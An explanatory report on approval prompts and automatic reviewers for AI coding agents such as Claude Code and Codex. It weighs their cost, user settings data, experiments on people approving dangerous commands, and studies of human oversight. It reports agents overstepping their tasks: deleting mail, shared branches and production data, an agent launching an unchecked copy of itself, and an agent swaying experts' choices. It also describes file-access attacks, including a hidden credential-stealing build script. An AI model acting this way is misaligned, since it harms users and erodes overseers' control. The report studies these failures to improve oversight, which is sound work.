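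Rare disasters are as hard for a firm to learn from as they are for an agent. If 999 in 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other one costs $5 million, the average is about $5,100, so even the weak human check pays for itself. A firm that drops the check will probably see hundreds of $100 accidents before the large one, and until then its records will make the decision look right.

Better models can also make human checks more or less worthwhile. If a new model makes a tenth as many harmful mistakes, the break-even loss for a person's check rises from $3,700 to $37,000. A check also costs more when the waiting agent could have been doing more valuable work. But people give better agents more dangerous jobs. An agent moved from sorting mail to managing a production database may make fewer mistakes and still need more checking, because each mistake costs much more.

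### Tools and agents across an economy

The largest estimate of what people would give up by keeping AI as a tool comes from the research organization RAND. Sytsma (2025) cites Gwern's argument in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* and tries to put a number on it. He models two versions of an advanced economy, calibrated mainly to the United States, from 2025 to 2045.

In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but can't work on its own. Output is

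Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and α is 0.35. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

N is the number of agents, and ω, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10, is the number of human workers one agent can replace. Agents can also do research. In Agent World each agent counts as 1 to 20 additional researchers, while in Tool World an AI tool makes a human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. More research raises A, although new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

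The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how many agents each unit can run. Starting at some date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also lets the number of agents grow faster than the amount of hardware. Sytsma ran both versions 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

On average, Tool World grew by 2.0 percent a year and Agent World by 5.8 percent. By 2045, Agent World's GDP averaged about 3.6 times Tool World's, though a few runs with explosive growth raise that figure. The median growth rates were 2.0 and 4.6 percent, which over twenty years would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2 percent of the runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

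Sytsma estimates that to make up for the growth lost through 2045, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth about 1.2 times a year's GDP to a planner who strongly dislikes risk and 2.8 times to one who hardly minds it. He considers this a fairly low bar, given what preventing human extinction would be worth. But if agents can start multiplying a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median case, or roughly 5 percent per month.

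A government might hesitate to delay agents because of these numbers, but they are a poor measure of what an approval step costs. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, so his model has no accidents for an approval step to prevent. He also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and rivalry between countries. He calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy held back by the size of its human population.

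Agent World grows faster because it has more workers, and an agent can add to the workforce even if it works in a sandbox and a person approves its plan. But people could not approve every action, because many of the model's runs have millions or billions of agents by 2045. In some of those runs, even plan approval would have to cover large groups of agents at once.

The most important assumption for businesses today is that agents can fully replace people. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much lower if work required both AI and people, because the supply of people would still limit the economy. Software development offers some evidence on this, since programmers have used AI heavily for several years.

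### More code, fewer releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widely used.

The effects grew with each generation of tools. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a project) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But the same developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and issued only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

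Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. Sytsma's Agent World assumes perfect substitution, where the elasticity is infinite.

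A small example shows what 0.25 means. Let X be the amount of AI-written code, let H be the human effort that turns it into a product, and give them equal weight, which is an assumption. Output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

One unit of code and one unit of human effort produce one unit of output. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

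Amdahl's law implies that a company can't get much more finished software just by removing approval prompts if they take up a small share of the time between an idea and a release. Yet as other steps get faster, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the time, so the pressure shifts to them.

Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose by varying amounts, but they found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures code quality only through signs such as downloads and ratings. Still, its results are a reason not to treat the amount of code as a measure of value.

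Anthropic offers a more direct estimate of the gain from removing prompts. Users on its team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer, submitted about 25 percent more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that other developers can review before it joins the main version. If the whole difference came from removing prompts, Amdahl's law would imply that the prompts had taken up a fifth of the time.

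That is probably too generous, because these users chose auto mode. People who run agents for hours have the most to gain from it and may submit more pull requests anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at a mid-sized software company were submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they started using the tools.

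Selection can also make a study understate the gain from AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tried to compare developers working with and without AI and concluded that its data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thinks this made the measured speed-up too small. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It also couldn't reliably measure working time for people who ran several agents at once, who are the people who fill the waiting time with other work. The refusals are evidence of strong demand for AI, but they don't show that these developers object to approving its actions.

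### Review becomes the bottleneck

The company that He and colleagues studied shows what can happen to a human step when the work before it speeds up. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the main version of the code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

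The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adoption raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. They consider even this closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was so favorable to AI.

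The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having software do more reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50 percent. A company that reports only how many of its changes a human has approved would miss much of this decline.

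Even so, people still caused delays. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month. He and his colleagues think the true difference is larger, because late in the study the company began reviewing and approving some changes automatically.

Human review probably costs enough for a manager to notice. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code tokens, or roughly $19 per pull request. At the assumed $90 an hour, 13 minutes of a reviewer's time costs about as much as the tokens for one pull request. Careful review of a large change can easily take longer, so the human check can cost more than the AI's work on the change.

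Losing human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and soon after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss many defects, and that code can become harder to maintain long before anyone has to undo it. The firm with one $5 million accident in 1,000 has the same problem, since a year of good results is weak evidence about rare or slow damage.

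Code review is a particularly important gap between planning and execution because an agent's bad code can't hurt customers until it is merged. Approval prompts interrupt the agent while it works, whereas a review before the merge lets it finish first. A company can drop most of the prompts and still have a person decide what reaches its customers, but only if it gives reviewers enough time to read the code.

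Developers disagree about whether to protect that time. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering the promised productivity, while others insist that people must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest toward removing human review, giving its agents the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

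## What have the makers of coding agents done with approval prompts?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose different defaults for approval prompts. In Claude Code, an automatic reviewer now answers most prompts unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, but as of early September a person still answered prompts by default.

### Claude Code drops most of its prompts

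Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its launch post for the alternative, and admitted that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two ways for users who disliked the prompts to avoid them. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which was safe but had to be reconfigured for each new capability. Or they could start it with a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions", which turned off every prompt and was unsafe in most situations.

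In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer, as a compromise between having users approve every action and skipping all checks. It began as a research preview that Team plan customers had to switch on, and Anthropic still advised them to use it in isolated environments.

Six months later, auto mode was the default for nearly everyone. In June, Anthropic (2026) let customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services opt in to it. By July they no longer had to opt in, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode, and Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect on August 14.

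Anthropic gave Enterprise, API and cloud customers more time so their administrators could review the change. It planned to switch them within about a month but took a little over seven weeks. According to Anthropic's release notes, the new default took effect on September 25 for cloud customers and on September 28 for every plan, in sessions started in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change applied to them.

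Some sessions still start in manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, these include sessions at organizations that have set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, and sessions that another program starts with no person watching. Anthropic had let some of these unattended sessions start in auto mode at the end of September but later reversed the decision. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, manual mode refuses any action in an unattended session that the developer hasn't approved in advance.

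Auto mode keeps some other prompts. Users can write rules that force a prompt, and organizations can require a person's approval for particular connected services. Claude Code also starts asking again after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For some highly destructive delete commands, it waits two minutes for an answer and then refuses the command, so that the agent can try something else instead of waiting eight hours overnight.

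Meanwhile, the product encourages people who still use manual mode to switch to auto mode. A prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and make the switch. When Claude presents a plan, the first option is normally to approve it and continue in auto mode. People still approve plans, but approving each step is now the second option. Since September 23, a usage report has also included an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled. People who had chosen another default get a one-time question about changing it.

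### Codex keeps the person at the sandbox boundary

An early OpenAI help page told Codex users to begin in "Suggest" mode and listed "auto-edit" and "full-auto" as alternatives. By spring 2026, Trębacz and colleagues write, users were choosing between Default mode, in which Codex asked a person before crossing the sandbox boundary, and Full Access mode, in which neither the sandbox nor the prompts applied.

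OpenAI added Auto-review in late April, about a month after Anthropic launched auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits whoever reviews the request. Some requests still go to the user, such as requests to operate another app on the computer.

In May, OpenAI's documentation still named the user as the default reviewer. In August, the company made Auto-review easier to select. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a commentator's post about a new release, users could turn it on for one session by adding "approve-for-me" when they started Codex, and OpenAI removed the old "full-auto" option.

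The default had not changed by early September. OpenAI's Chinese documentation, *权限* ("Permissions"), advised people to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appeared in the menu, and then select it themselves.

| Action | Claude Code's old default | Claude Code's new default | Codex's default, early September 2026 |
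|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an ordinary project file | A person approves | Runs | Runs |
| Run a command that changes files in the project | A person approves | Automatic reviewer decides | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Use the internet | A person approves | Automatic reviewer decides | A person approves |
| Change files outside the project | A person approves | Automatic reviewer decides | A person approves |

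The table leaves out individual rules and exceptions, but it shows why the two companies faced different pressure. Because of its sandbox, Codex already avoided most of the prompts that Claude Code's old default produced. Anthropic therefore had more prompts to remove, which may be why it changed its default first.

Two companies are a small sample of the industry. Most of the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed still offered approval prompts, though a product that offers them can also let users turn them off.

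### What users did when prompts were the default

The best evidence of demand dates from before August 2026, when Claude Code users still had to act to turn off the prompts. Since then, many people have been in auto mode only because their sessions start there, so its popularity is weaker evidence of what they want.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that more experienced Claude Code users used full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without any manual approval, more often. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

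The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. People who hate interruptions may be more likely to become such heavy users, so the rise may come partly from a change in who is left in the sample. Anthropic adds that some people may have been setting up the product to suit preferences they already had. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions still involved some manual approval.

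Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That seems plausible, but interrupting an agent protects less than approving its actions in advance. Summer Yue interrupted her agent after it had started deleting her mail. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Most of this looks like steering, and the study doesn't show how many interruptions prevented harm. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more steering.

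Anthropic's third measure is the length of a turn, which is how long Claude works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical turn hardly changed, at about 45 seconds, so the increase is evidence about a small group of ambitious users. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled and many people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

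The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause and that its existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the higher success rate needs independent confirmation.

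Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called these stops an important form of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask. Yet by November, according to its documentation, auto mode nudged Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions relied on them.

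In the February study, 35 percent of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 percent were to request approval or confirmation. Asking fewer questions may therefore affect the quality of the work more than its safety. But the new default has weakened a human check that the company was recommending nine months earlier. The reviewer doesn't replace that check because, although it can block a dangerous command, it can't determine which of two reasonable designs the user would have picked.

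### Rules that let almost anything through

Anthropic published more direct evidence in August, based on people's settings in June 2026. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands to run without a prompt. Some of these rules were narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests. Others allowed any command, or any command that runs a Python program, which is nearly as broad because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

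Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent had rules of the Python kind, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that disabled most of the protection. In the second, only about 24 percent of active users wrote such a rule. The first reading seems more likely because the two figures add up to 48 percent, close to the 49.5 percent of active users who had written rules. Anthropic also says that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

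Sixty-two percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines people who removed every safeguard with people who once got tired of approving the same harmless command, so it's weak evidence of how many wanted no checks.

The strongest figure is the 25 percent of interactive sessions that started with permission checks off. The users in those sessions had decided not to see prompts at all, rather than approving them carelessly. Some were probably working in isolated environments, where skipping the checks is much less dangerous, and heavy users count more because the figure is a share of sessions, not people. Anthropic gives no sample sizes for any of the June figures and doesn't break them down by type of user.

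Trębacz and colleagues found similar behavior among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with "python", and one person's settings always let Codex start a second copy of itself with the checks off. By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that Codex's desktop version used inside the company. An agent that runs unattended for hours uses far more tokens than one that keeps stopping, so this doesn't mean that most employees preferred Auto-review.

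One customer built an automatic reviewer before Anthropic offered one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, had a small model check each action that Claude Code proposed. The model approved the 90 percent that were routine, and Zhou's program sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but the company thought it would be too dangerous, on security and legal grounds, to skip them altogether. Zhou gave up his project when Anthropic released auto mode.

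Anthropic chose which customers to write about, and they are naturally enthusiastic, so it is more telling that people at all three companies in Vorwerck's article kept some manual checks. Zhou reads Claude's comments on his colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode for work on production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve Slack messages or emails to other people.

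The person with the crowded inbox would make the same distinction between deleting newsletters and writing to clients. Some people want more prompts than they get. In *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a way to approve every code change and wondered whether the company had removed that option. This is a single complaint, but Codex's sandbox does allow such changes without a prompt.

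### People are still involved in most actions

The February study also contains evidence that people are still involved in most of what agents do. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software. Claude judged that 73 percent had a human in the loop in some way, 80 percent came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, and 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

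These calls came from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, so the figures don't describe users of Claude Code. The data also predate auto mode. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But customers may review an agent's work later in systems Anthropic can't see, which would raise the true figure.

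A person can also be "in the loop in some way" without approving each action, for example by giving the instructions and following the conversation. Humans were involved in 67 percent of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent for the simplest. If customers give agents harder tasks over time, average involvement will probably fall even if nobody changes a setting.

The 0.8 percent of actions that were irreversible may matter more for the design of prompts. If each check takes 20 seconds, a person could approve the 8 irreversible actions in every 1,000 in less than three minutes, which would cause little delay. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, by comparison, 72 in every 1,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary, and most of those were harmless.

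Developers still need a way to identify the eight irreversible actions in every 1,000, and software rules can't always do this. Claude also assessed each action separately, so its estimate can miss a series of reversible steps that together do lasting damage. Even a rate of eight in 1,000 matters for an agent that runs for hours. If irreversible actions occurred at random at that rate, an agent taking 100 actions would have about a 55 percent chance of taking at least one.

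### Why did the prompts go?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite user frustration, lost productivity and safety as reasons for automatic review. Competition between the two companies is an inferred motive, since neither mentions it.

The evidence for user demand is strong, since so many people turned prompts off while prompts were the default. They objected to the number of interruptions. The settings data don't show that they wanted to give up approving plans or messages to clients, and Vorwerck's interviews suggest they wanted to keep doing so. A developer could have met much of the demand with a better sandbox, as OpenAI had already done for Codex.

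Productivity is hard to separate from demand because people dislike prompts partly for the time they take. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to get permission for a routine web request. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. But removing prompts lengthens the time between interruptions almost by definition, so this is poor evidence of more output.

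Anthropic also has a product reason to reduce approval prompts. It says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. A customer who has to approve every command can't get the main benefit of such a model, so its developer gains from fewer prompts even if no competitor has removed any.

The evidence for rivalry is circumstantial. The two companies released their automatic reviewers about a month apart. When Anthropic announced its new default, it published a comparison in which prompt injection attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code than against Codex. Anthropic was clearly competing for customers, but that comparison was about safety rather than the number of prompts.

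Other facts are hard to explain by competition alone. OpenAI kept its default for at least several weeks after Anthropic changed its own. Similar complaints from users could have led both companies to the same idea independently. Engineers at both companies also adopted automatic review, though neither company had to win them as customers. Their choice suggests that the convenience of running an agent unattended can be enough reason to remove prompts, even without pressure from a competitor.

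The companies openly say they believe automatic review is safer, but Anthropic offered auto mode to people who wanted fewer prompts before it had published evidence that the feature was safer than prompts. In March, it claimed that auto mode was less risky than skipping all permission checks. In August, after several months of testing, it claimed that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. It made auto mode the default once it had that evidence. Anthropic probably built auto mode because users wanted fewer prompts, and the test results may be why it felt able to make it the default for people who hadn't asked for it.

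A belief in safety can't be the whole explanation either. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that the friction of approving actions harms security, and report good results for their reviewer, but OpenAI still left the person in charge at the sandbox boundary. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its reviewer blocks production deployments by default, which covers part of that risk. For the rest, a user now has to remember to leave auto mode, whereas the old default would have shown a prompt.

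That user loses less safety if they wouldn't have read the prompt carefully. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved the dangerous command.

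## Do people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them?

In Anthropic's experiment, most people did not stop a harmful action when asked to approve it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered approval prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

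Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 percent). Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
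| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the software. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5 percent. If they had done as well on these as on the rest, they would have refused about 16. Their lower refusal rate on these commands raises the break-even loss for adding a person to an automatic reviewer from the earlier $33,000 to about $88,000, though six refusals are too few to make that figure precise.

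Testers also did worse as sessions got longer, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the approvals. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands and still approved more than 870.

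Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following one person as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that had answered at least 50, and some of the decline would come from their haste rather than from fatigue.

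### Would people take more care with their own code?

People would probably stop harmful actions more often in real use than in the tests, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Someone who knows that nobody will need the files on a test machine has little reason to protect them, and approving a destructive command may be the quickest way to get on with the job. A developer whose disk holds three weeks of work that isn't backed up would have more reason to read the prompt.

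Other features of the experiment should have helped the testers do better than ordinary users. They knew someone was watching their work, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which an overeager agent's actions often aren't. People working on their own code would have to catch harmful commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match the reviewer's 89 percent. That seems unlikely, although nobody has run the same test on people's own projects.

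Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against miscounting but not against a test that happens to suit the software. An automatic reviewer that compares each action with the user's request should easily spot a command unrelated to the task, and Anthropic's reviewer did worse in an earlier test on real cases of overeager behavior. The experiment also did not measure what share of harmless commands each side would refuse. Without that, the catch rates mean little, because a reviewer that refused everything would score 100 percent.

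Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

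This comparison uses people's own projects, but it has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode. If many people switch out of auto mode for risky production work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. But they show that people approved some very damaging actions, or wrote rules that allowed them.

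### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August, the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users click "approve" by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

That second point undermines the first. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve 99.9 percent, while someone who approved everything without looking would reach 100 percent. Both rates are above 97 percent and almost the same, although only the perfect reviewer would stop the harmful action.

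Real users refuse about 30 prompts in every 1,000. If harmful actions are as rare as in this example, nearly all of those refusals have some other cause, such as a clumsy command or a change of mind. The rise in approvals from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less attentive, that the models improved, or that the people who refused most often moved to auto mode.

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, about four and a half times the 3 percent of commands that users refuse in ordinary work. These are different groups of people, but the gap suggests that the testers weren't clicking completely at random. After 50 prompts, their refusal rate was 5 percent, barely above the ordinary rate.

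These rates also give a rough idea of how much reassurance human approval provides. If one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, and people approve 86.4 percent of harmful actions and 97 percent of all actions, then about 0.9 in 1,000 approved actions are harmful. An approved action is therefore about a tenth less likely to be harmful than a proposed one.

### From security warnings to agents

Researchers worried about this long before coding agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. She noted that the less often an automatic system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2015 brain-scan study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues on habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Anderson's group reported that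 people habituate less to security warnings that change their appearance.

Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts with browser warnings about insecure connections, which they cite people as clicking through without reading over 90 percent of the time. Click-through rates have the same weakness as approval rates, because many of the websites that trigger these warnings are harmless. A click also doesn't show whether the person read the warning.

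People may ignore prompts because of habituation, but they may also have decided that reading them isn't worth the time. If each prompt takes 20 seconds to read and one in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a person has to read for more than five and a half hours, on average, to find one. Changing how prompts look might help with habituation, but it wouldn't make reading them more worthwhile. Asking less often about harmless actions would help with both problems.

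Many developers who say they review their agents' code carefully still approve some actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

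The survey asked about seven types of action. Developers were least likely to approve an agent's request with little scrutiny when it involved reading passwords or other sensitive files, but 21 percent still often did so. For requests to access the internet or connected services, 36 percent often did. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

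Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

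The respondents described their own habits. Wu and colleagues recruited them online and don't claim that they are typical of all developers. They point out that approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be reasonable, and they didn't ask whether people had set up rules that already handled such commands. The survey shows that skipping prompts is common among people who work carefully, but it can't show how many harmful actions got through as a result.

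### What if the prompt doesn't show the danger?

Attention helps only if the approval prompt contains enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to people's files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without any approval prompts.) In 158 reports, the agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 described a working attack, and the other 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

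Zhong and colleagues listed failed user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. A few reports fell into both groups. So in most of the 105, the user was never asked to approve the action.

Even a careful reader would have missed the danger in some of the prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A command to build a software project also looks routine, even if one of the project's components hides a script that reads the user's login keys. In another example, Codex showed the user a long chain of commands to replace one word in a file. One option was to approve it and never be asked again about the command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option for a harmless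 edit would also have approved much more dangerous ones.

We can't use the collection to estimate how often approval prompts work, because people post about a disk that an agent has wiped, but hardly anyone posts about a deletion they refused. The reports also come mostly from people who use the popular products and know how to file a bug report. The study does establish that some failures have nothing to do with fatigue. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw commands that were clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts that hide the danger.

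### People reject plans more often than single actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. This suggests that the form of the check matters, and that the same people who click through prompts will object when a decision seems worth making.

But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a person has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, whether or not it is part of a plan. The chance that they object to at least one of 16 steps is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent. So people could object to 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single steps without paying more attention to each step. Even then, plan approval would be a better use of a person's time, because they would be interrupted once instead of 16 times.

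People also reject plans because they prefer a different design or forgot to mention something, so a rejection doesn't always mean that an accident was prevented. And the harmful action may never appear in the plan. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project. Claude searched for matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own machine. Most people would have approved a plan that said "delete old branches".

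An Anthropic study from October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, raises a different problem with relying on a person's judgment of a plan. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from coincidence) to analyze data with Claude Code, estimate how well an advice program for farms had worked, and recommend whether to expand or end it. The specialists made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options.

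For every choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had to make an honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know about the coin. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, whereas 50 percent would have meant that it had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, participants who had already taken a position before the agent argued for its own switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent when it agreed.

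The participants were often unaware of this influence, or at least didn't mention it. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent's effect on that recommendation was smaller, about 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

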